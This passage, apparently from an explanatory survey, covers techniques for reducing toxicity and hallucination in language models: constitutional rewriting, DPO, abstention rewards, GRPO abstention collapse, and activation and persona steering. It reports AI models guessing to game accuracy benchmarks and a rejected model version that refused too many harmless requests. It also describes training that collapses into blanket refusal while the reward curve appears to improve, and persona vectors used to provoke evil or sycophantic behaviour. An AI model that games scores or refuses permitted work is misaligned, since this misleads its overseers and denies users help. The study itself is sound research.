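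A much smaller set of examples, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked at least as well. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewrite, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. These tests measure misconduct by agents, not toxic output or hallucination, so they are only indirect evidence here.

A judge's mistakes can pass to the model trained on its selections. When Kutasov and colleagues selected the temptation examples with the preference model from RLHF instead of a language model with written instructions, the result was worse than 15%. They attribute this to the preference model being poor at judging how an agent should behave in such a setting. This is evidence against AI judges in general, but stronger evidence against the judge trained on preferences than against the one following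 written instructions.

Models that learned the constitution from documents recalled it better and hallucinated less about it than models that learned the same content from chats. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that training on chats full of unfamiliar facts teaches the assistant to make things up. This is plausible, but Kaplan and colleagues found little support for a similar theory when they tested it with imaginary place names.

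### Training directly on pairs of replies

AI feedback in the style of Constitutional AI still needs a reward model and a round of reinforcement learning. DPO needs neither. It takes a prompt x, a better reply y₁ and a worse reply y₂, and trains the language model to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) ÷ π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) ÷ π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] )

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply y, which is the product of its token probabilities.
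- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training. The ratio of the two shows how much more or less likely the reply has become.
- σ is the same function as in the loss for a reward model.
- β sets how far the model has to move from the copy to satisfy the formula.

The formula is the reward-model loss from RLHF with β times the log ratio in place of the reward model's score. For example, suppose the untrained model answers a prompt with a certain polite reply 2% of the time and a certain abusive one 4% of the time. The table uses β = 0.1 and natural logarithms.

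| Stage | Polite reply | Abusive reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 4% | 0.69 |
| After successful training | 4% | 1% | 0.59 |
| After training that goes wrong | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. In the second row, the polite reply's ratio has doubled (log 2 = 0.69) and the abusive reply's ratio has fallen to a quarter (log 0.25 = −1.39). The difference between the logarithms is 2.08. Multiplying it by β gives 0.208, and the loss is 0.59.

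The third row has the lowest loss even though the polite reply has become less likely, because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. If both become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other replies, which may be fine or terrible.

This happens in practice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, collected training ideas from experienced safety researchers, one of whom avoided DPO for this reason. That researcher cited an experiment in which DPO on a small set of pairs was meant to raise the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct but cut it from 74.4% to 33.4%.

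With a small β, the formula requires a large change in the replies' relative likelihood. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 requires making the better reply nine times as likely relative to the worse one if β is 1, and about 3.5 billion times as likely if β is 0.1. Spread over a 100-token reply, the second change is about 25% per token.

### DPO against toxic text

The pairs can be made without human raters. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) rewrites toxic sentences and uses the rewrite as the better reply and the original as the worse one. This resembles the revision step of Constitutional AI, except that the model also learns from the version it should avoid. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) used 24,576 contrasting pairs to train four models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama-3.1-8B, to study what DPO changes inside them, which a later section covers.

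Byun and Shin (2024), in *Large Language Model Detoxification*, found that DPO reduced toxicity more than instruction tuning, in which a model only imitates good answers. The 4chan experiment of Li and colleagues suggests that DPO's advantage depends on the model. DPO worked much better than imitation on the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text, but the two worked about equally well on the model pretrained on clean text. A model that seldom writes abuse may have less to learn from examples of it, though Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

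### AI agents that search for training methods

Chen and colleagues gave AI more of the work by having agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten faults. One fault was hallucination, meaning claims that a supplied source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared the score with one another. The rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model or using any test data.

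The small model for hallucination was Llama-3.2-3B, and the best of about 200 methods closed 40% of the gap between its original scores and perfect ones. That method also improved the model on a test of summaries that the agents never saw. Instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, including hallucination, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

Across all ten faults, 56% of the 1,601 proposals used imitation of example answers and 28% used DPO or a close relative. But how often agents proposed a method was a poor guide to how well it worked. When the fault was hiding uncertainty, the agents began with imitation and switched to preference methods once these scored better. In a separate trial on sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), agents restricted to imitation closed at most 6% of the gap. Letting them also train the model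 towards the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, much like the self-distillation of Kaplan and colleagues, raised that to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The best unrestricted method used steering to make the frozen copy less sycophantic before the model learned from it.

In a larger trial, twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B on ten kinds of harm at once, including abuse. An AI auditor held 548 hostile conversations with each new version, and an AI judge scored them. The table shows how much of the gap two versions closed on the three kinds of harm closest to this topic. Chen and colleagues accepted the first version and rejected the second because it refused too many harmless requests.

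| Kind of harm | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |

A judge that checked only for harm would have picked the version on the right. It would also have rated gibberish highly, which contains nothing harmful. Chen and colleagues foresaw both problems and added separate checks for needless refusals and incoherent text. These checks are a workable answer to the worry about flawed judges, but they cover only the flaws that someone anticipated.

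The method has also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 put together about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on the 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a similar audit, and the released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The early version had already had some safety training, so the examples don't account for all of its improvement.

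Misinformation improved least of the ten harms in the rejected GLM version and second least in the accepted one. Written rules probably work better against abuse than against misinformation, because a judge can usually recognise an insult from the conversation alone. To enforce a rule against inventing facts, however, the judge has to know the facts, or at least be able to tell when the model doesn't know them.

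## The case for rewarding models that admit ignorance

On questions with known answers, a program can replace the AI judge by checking each reply against an answer key. The developer then only has to decide how many points to give for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Supporters think that the usual scoring trains models to guess, and that better scoring would train them to abstain when unsure.

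Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund.

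Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to remove hallucinations because developers choose their models, data and algorithms by accuracy on benchmarks, which rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes from the same analysis that hallucination is avoidable because a model can always abstain, even though accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer.

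### Why guessing pays

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A model that is 60% sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know." Even at 1% confidence, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, "I don't know" might score a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations scores a 5 or 6.

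This scoring can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, for a net score of about −56. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest, for a net score of about −5. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that its accuracy had been lower because it abstained more often and not because it lacked knowledge.

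### What a penalty changes

The classic remedy is to take points off for errors. If p is the chance that an answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong one, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

With a penalty of 3, the guess at 60% confidence now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining for 0 points is better. Answering pays only when the expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L ÷ (1 + L)

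The right-hand side is the threshold t, which is 0 with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1 (as in the net score), 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, since getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong does more harm than getting an acronym wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. They also want to add such rules to the benchmarks developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when most leaderboard scores measure accuracy.

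### Telling the model the rule

In a test of this idea, four models answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with and without a simple method for reducing hallucination. With the method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's scores under both conditions.

| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Net score, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
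|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when the rule was hidden, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score. The small gains in accuracy came from picking the better of the two answers, not from abstaining, because the researchers used a different version of the check when there was no penalty.

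Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often. Without the check, they scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Their scoring also doesn't account for useful hedges such as "I would guess". The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy discourages developers from adopting the check, but it doesn't measure how often developers have rejected such methods for that reason.

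Users can also try rewarding admissions of ignorance in a prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for a confidence score and added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, they then made it guess to see whether abstaining had prevented a mistake.

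On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from about 52% of all questions to 20%, and its correct answers fell from 45% to 36%. It abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Under these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. A well-calibrated model that did so would be wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was wrong on 35.5%.

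For that model, ranking the answers by stated confidence and dropping the lowest worked slightly better (32.3% wrong for the same number of answers), though I-CALM did better on average across the three models tested. Merely permitting "I don't know" gave inconsistent results, with GPT-5 mini answering 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answering 0.2%.

### How ordinary reinforcement learning erodes abstention

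Scoring answers only as right or wrong does more damage when it is used to train models than when it is used to test them. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that models trained this way invent missing conditions to answer unanswerable questions.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) found that it matters greatly whether the training set includes unanswerable questions, such as one that asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. On these questions, their reward gives 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. After this training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and also identified the problem on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training set, the model abstained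 on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones was 67.5%, compared with 57.2% when they were included.

A developer could get much of this benefit without training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1 also learns to recognise faulty questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge. On answerable questions, its reward was −1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so even a wrong guess scored better than abstaining. Removing that penalty raised the abstention rate on answerable questions from 20.4% to 36.2%.

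### Giving "I don't know" its own reward

To discourage guessing on ordinary questions as well, *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the middle value, the reward r for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, so the model should answer only if its confidence, p, is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

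| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Qwen got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong when "I don't know" was among the options. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it made far fewer errors but also gave far fewer correct answers, so its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, hardly changed (38.1 before, 37.7 after). If each error subtracted three points instead of one, the score would have risen from −16.5 to 17.1. Whether this training is an improvement therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small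 differences in the table mean little.

The reward can't reinforce a reply that the model never gives. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards, even though it got 34% of them wrong and 66% right. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it first on examples in which they had replaced 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This reduced wrong answers to 26% but also reduced right answers to 35%, so the net score was much lower.

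### When training collapses into silence

Granite's total silence at a reward of 0.3 is an extreme case of a common problem. Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to one question, and the algorithm compares them:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group of eight replies contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the three-way reward, the average reward is −0.75. Each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58, so the model learns to abstain.

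In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, the model learns about abstention mostly from groups like this one. When they repeated TruthRL's method with small batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. At that point all the replies in a group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that a collapse can happen without GRPO, and that the usual safeguard doesn't prevent it. The safeguard is the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which RLHF also uses. If a is the model's probability of answering, the push from the reward and the pull of the safeguard both contain the factor:

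a × (1 − a)

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01%. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither force can easily get it answering again. But its average reward has risen from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The proof applies when answering every question would lose points on average, when abstaining is a separate choice during training, and when the same limited mechanism decides whether to answer easy and hard questions. Under these conditions, training on the hard questions can make the model abstain on the easy ones too. The first condition fits the results of Jha and colleagues. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite, which had started with more wrong answers than right ones, came to abstain on most questions, and Qwen did not. This condition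 is also easy to meet on difficult questions, such as those in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, where most models had negative net scores.

Che and colleagues also produced the collapse in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia and tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 100% to less than 1%, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. As a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token, so the researchers don't yet know whether models that word their refusals freely would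 collapse in the same way.

GRPO can also cancel the penalty that the developer chose. If seven replies in a group of eight abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but once answers become rare, GRPO trains it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

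### Matching the reward to what the model knows

KARL avoids the collapse by making the reward depend on the whole group of replies. If at least one reply is correct, Gao and colleagues assume that the model can answer the question, so abstaining loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If no reply is correct, abstaining gains a point.

In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward instead. Under this reward, errors and abstentions both earn 0, so a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect. This gives the model time to improve its answers before it learns to abstain. When every question in that stage uses the plain reward, the model stops abstaining, so the second stage has no abstentions to reward.

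The table gives results for NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / abstained / wrong | Net score | Qwen2.5 7B: right / abstained / wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | −16.6 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 12.6 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 | −26.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 23.4 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 6.8 |
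| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.0 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 2.1 |

Apart from the plain reward on Llama, KARL is the only method here that reduced wrong answers without also reducing right ones. Gao and colleagues rank it first for both models by a reliability score that penalizes heavy abstention. By net score, the three-way reward did better than KARL for Qwen, but KARL did better for both models on three other sets of questions. KARL also did less damage to Llama's accuracy on a reasoning test, lowering it from 64.3% to 62.5%, while the three-way reward lowered it to 53.4%. One weakness of KARL is that a single lucky guess makes a question count as known, and the model then loses points for abstaining on it.

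*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-way reward but adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention, where q is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This raises the advantage by 1 if every attempt failed and lowers it by 1 if every attempt succeeded. *TIAR* adds the term after calculating the other advantages, because a larger reward for abstaining would raise the group's average reward and weaken the training signal from a rare correct answer.

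The evidence for TIAR is thin. Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should often decline. They measured abstention with a score that counts both missed and needless abstentions. With Llama, TIAR beat the three-way reward on 17 of 31 question sets, about what chance would give, and average accuracy was almost the same. They ran the training only once. In the abstract, they claim the best score in five of six categories, but the results table shows at most two for Llama and three for Qwen, including ties.

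### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and the developer sets a threshold for abstaining only when people start using the model. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = α × y + 1 − (y − c)²

The squared term, known as the Brier score, gives the lowest average penalty when a model honestly reports how likely its answer is to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 points for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

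Without the term α × y, the model could get the full reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1 for the reward to always favor better answers. Damani and colleagues had already trained models on a combination of correctness and the Brier score in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

With α set to 2, Qwen2.5-1.5B did not collapse. The share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% on the first measure and 94% accuracy. The developer can also change the confidence threshold without retraining, which the three-way reward doesn't allow.

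In these experiments, however, a probe read the confidence from the model's activations. Che and colleagues did not test the confidence a model states in words. They cite evidence that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

### Rewards for long answers

All of these methods need each reply to be right, wrong or an abstention. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward works poorly for long answers, since a biography can contain 18 true claims and two false ones. An automatic fact-checker can split the text into separate claims, look up each one and reward the share it can confirm. Rewarding only that share would favor saying very little, because the biography would score 90% and one sentence correctly stating the person's nationality would score 100%. The reward therefore also has to count how much relevant information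 the answer gives.

The checker's mistakes also become part of the reward. Even the simpler task of recognising an abstention is difficult for a small model. The AI judge that Pan and colleagues used to score AbstentionBench had matched human annotators only 82.3% of the time.

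## The case for adjusting the model's activations and weights

With reward training, the developer doesn't choose which parts of the model change. Some researchers prefer to alter the model's activations directly. They think toxicity and truthfulness correspond to recognisable patterns there, which a developer can find and change. This takes a few dozen to a few hundred example texts, adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and is easy to undo. A more lasting version edits the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

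### How a steering vector works

The usual technique adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations while the model writes:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the trait, such as polite and abusive comments.
2. Run every text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations of each set.
4. Subtract the average for the unwanted texts from the average for the wanted ones. The difference is the steering vector, v.
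5. When the model generates text, add a multiple of v to that layer's activations at every token.

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here α sets the strength. Suppose a layer has only two activations (real layers have thousands) and the developer runs three texts of each kind.

| | Toxic texts | Polite texts | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | 2, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
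| Second activation | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

The steering vector is (−4, 0). If the model is about to write an insult and its activations are (7, 5), adding the vector at strength 1 changes them to (3, 5), which is within the polite range. But the same vector would move a harmless text's activations from (2, 4) to (−2, 4), which is outside the range of all six texts. The next layer then receives numbers unlike those it handled in training, and the output can become nonsense.

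### Steering towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential version of this approach, targeted falsehood in LLaMA-7B. It trained a probe for each of the model's attention heads, the small units in each layer that carry information between tokens. The probes learned to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, so the model seemed to contain information that its answers didn't reflect.

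The researchers then steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

θ is the direction from false answers to true ones, scaled to length 1, and σ is the normal spread of the activations along it. With α at 15, each head moved 15 times that spread.

Steering raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". But steering also made the models' answers less informative. Vicuna, another LLaMA variant, went from 55.6% to 88.6% truthful, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

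TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats popular myths, a narrower problem than hallucination. On ordinary trivia questions, where the model had to prefer the right answer to a plausible wrong one, steering raised accuracy only from 89.6% to 91.1%. Prompting also did better than steering when every method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. Plain LLaMA scored 49.5% with worked examples in the prompt, 43.5% with steering and 36.1% with fine-tuning. Steering and worked examples together reached 51.4%.

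### Moving activations into the normal range

Adding the same vector everywhere can overshoot. In the invented example, subtracting 4 turns the toxic values 2, 6 and 10 into −2, 2 and 6, and two of those three are outside the polite range of 1 to 3. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, proposed stretching or squeezing each activation as well as shifting it:

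new activation = ω × old activation + β

The program finds ω and β by sorting the toxic and polite values from smallest to largest, pairing them in that order and fitting a straight line to the pairs. In the example, ω is 0.25 and β is 0.5, and the toxic values become exactly 1, 2 and 3. The program adjusts one layer at a time because a change in one layer changes the next layer's input.

The researchers, who work at Apple, gave two models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier.

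| Method | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | Llama 3 8B: toxicity | Llama 3 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 53.1% | 5.80% | 65.3% |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.74% | 52.6% | 1.60% | 64.7% |
| Shift only | 0.54% | 51.6% | 1.38% | 64.7% |
| Stretch and shift | 0.56% | 51.3% | 1.35% | 64.5% |

The stretching made almost no difference to toxicity, but the method's strength setting needs no search. A setting of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and 1 applies the full change to the activations. A setting of 1 worked best on both models, whereas the best strength for inference-time intervention was 8 on one model and 3 on the other. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, stretching and shifting raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 33.2%, compared with 30.1% for inference-time intervention.

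The absolute toxicity figures depend heavily on the scorer. When Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model as the scorer instead, it rated 15.0% of the unsteered Llama's continuations as toxic and 6.7% of the steered ones.

### Steering only when needed

Most text needs no correction, so a steering method that acts on every token does damage for nothing. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each layer. The gate is a small classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how much the current activation resembles those of toxic text:

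new activation = (1 − gate) × old activation + gate × steered activation

The gate can be added to almost any steering method. The researchers needed only 96 sentences to build both the gate and the steering: 32 toxic ones, 32 non-toxic ones to steer towards, and 32 that should not trigger steering.

They demonstrated the idea by steering a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with an ordinary steering vector continued it as a programming question. With the gate, the model continued the tale normally, even at twice the steering strength. The results were worse for prompts that mentioned bananas. One gated continuation, about a monkey's breakfast, avoided bananas but drifted into gibberish about text files.

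For toxicity, they used prompts designed to provoke abuse. They chose each method's strength to minimise toxicity while keeping the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text within 5% and the drop in MMLU accuracy within 3%. The table gives toxicity in percent. LinEAS learns the shifts for all layers together.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
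| Steering vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Steering vector with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate helped every time, but much toxicity remained in the largest model. On that model, an older method that only switches steering on or off came close to the gate's result, with 11.1%.

### Steering single features

A vector built from averages captures every difference between the two sets of texts, including topic and style. A sparse autoencoder can isolate something narrower. It is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of thousands of features, with few active at once, and each feature has its own direction. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) refers to an earlier demonstration in which researchers strengthened a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and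 Claude 3 Sonnet began talking about the bridge.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used this technique to reduce abusive output. They fed profane and derogatory words to GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, found the features that activated most often, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight per layer. They then either set a feature to zero or subtracted a multiple of its direction from the activations. They tested the models on 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

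Setting features to zero reduced toxicity less than DPO did, but subtracting a single feature at strengths of 2 and above brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, below the scores for DPO, fine-tuning and a prompt. However, at strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent, and incoherent text is rarely abusive. Gemma stayed fluent at almost all settings, and its toxicity score fell to 0.11. Goyal and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma stayed fluent because of its larger size or its different type of autoencoder.

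At the highest steering strength, GPT-2's scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed about the same, even though its writing had become unreadable. These benchmarks mostly require a model to choose among supplied answers, so it can do well without writing a readable sentence. The stable MMLU scores in other steering studies are therefore less reassuring than they appear.

Features have the advantage that a developer can check which words activate each one before deciding to suppress it. Finer features aren't always better for steering. When the researchers used an autoencoder with 65,000 features instead of 16,000, toxicity split into several narrow features, and subtracting one of them left the score 0.062 higher on average. Subtracting the combined direction of all the toxic features nearly eliminated the difference.

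### Why results vary

The same steering method can work much better on one model or topic than on another. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) built a separate vector for each kind of harm. On Llama 3 8B, steering reduced unsafe replies to prompts about hate, harassment and violence from 92.5% to zero. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced unsafe replies about adult content only from 70% to 60%.

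The choice of contrasting texts seems to affect coherence a great deal. When Ghosh and colleagues contrasted hateful questions with harmless rewrites, Llama 3's coherence score fell from 2.97 to 1.87. When they used ordinary instructions on other subjects as the contrast instead, the score fell only from 2.95 to 2.73, and unsafe replies still fell to zero. They also steered a different layer in that run, so the texts may not explain the whole difference.

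*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps the intervention fixed and changes only the activations used to build the steering vector. The choice of activations substantially changed the success rate on three models. The most useful activations came from the moment when a model was about to produce or continue the target behaviour. Activations from text that merely contained the behaviour were less reliable.

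### Persona vectors

One procedure can produce vectors for both malice and hallucination. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. As Lambert explains, a developer only has to describe the trait in ordinary language. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the steps for hallucination and sycophancy. Contrasting instructions draw out replies with and without the trait, a judge checks the replies, and the difference in average activations gives one vector per layer. That study uses the vectors to provoke the traits, but the same vectors can also be used to weaken them.

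Developers can subtract a persona vector during generation, as with other forms of steering. Less intuitively, they can add the vector for a fault during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. If the training data would push the model towards hallucination, the vector already supplies that push, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developers then remove the vector after fine-tuning.

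Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared steering during training with steering during generation when teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Either method of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, about 20 out of 100. Steering during generation cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and lowered the model's MMLU score, while steering during training kept accuracy at 79% and left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

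Chen and Arditi had predicted the increase in hallucination, based on a theory similar to the one Kaplan and colleagues came to doubt. Both groups could be right, because Kaplan and colleagues measured how many old facts a model lost, while Chen and Arditi measured how much it made up.

A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data meant to bring out hallucination, and even at the highest steering strength the models still scored between 70% and 95% for the trait. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, and because the audit's data promoted hallucination much more directly.

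The hallucination vector had a larger effect on harmful replies, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4%. Tang and colleagues suspect that much of this drop came from restoring refusals that the fine-tuning data had eroded. The improvement was a side effect, and side effects can also be harmful. Steering against sycophancy raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate on the same test from 8.2% to 11.9%, though each result comes from a single run, so a change this small may be noise. MMLU scores hardly changed as steering strength increased, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed both changes.

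### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

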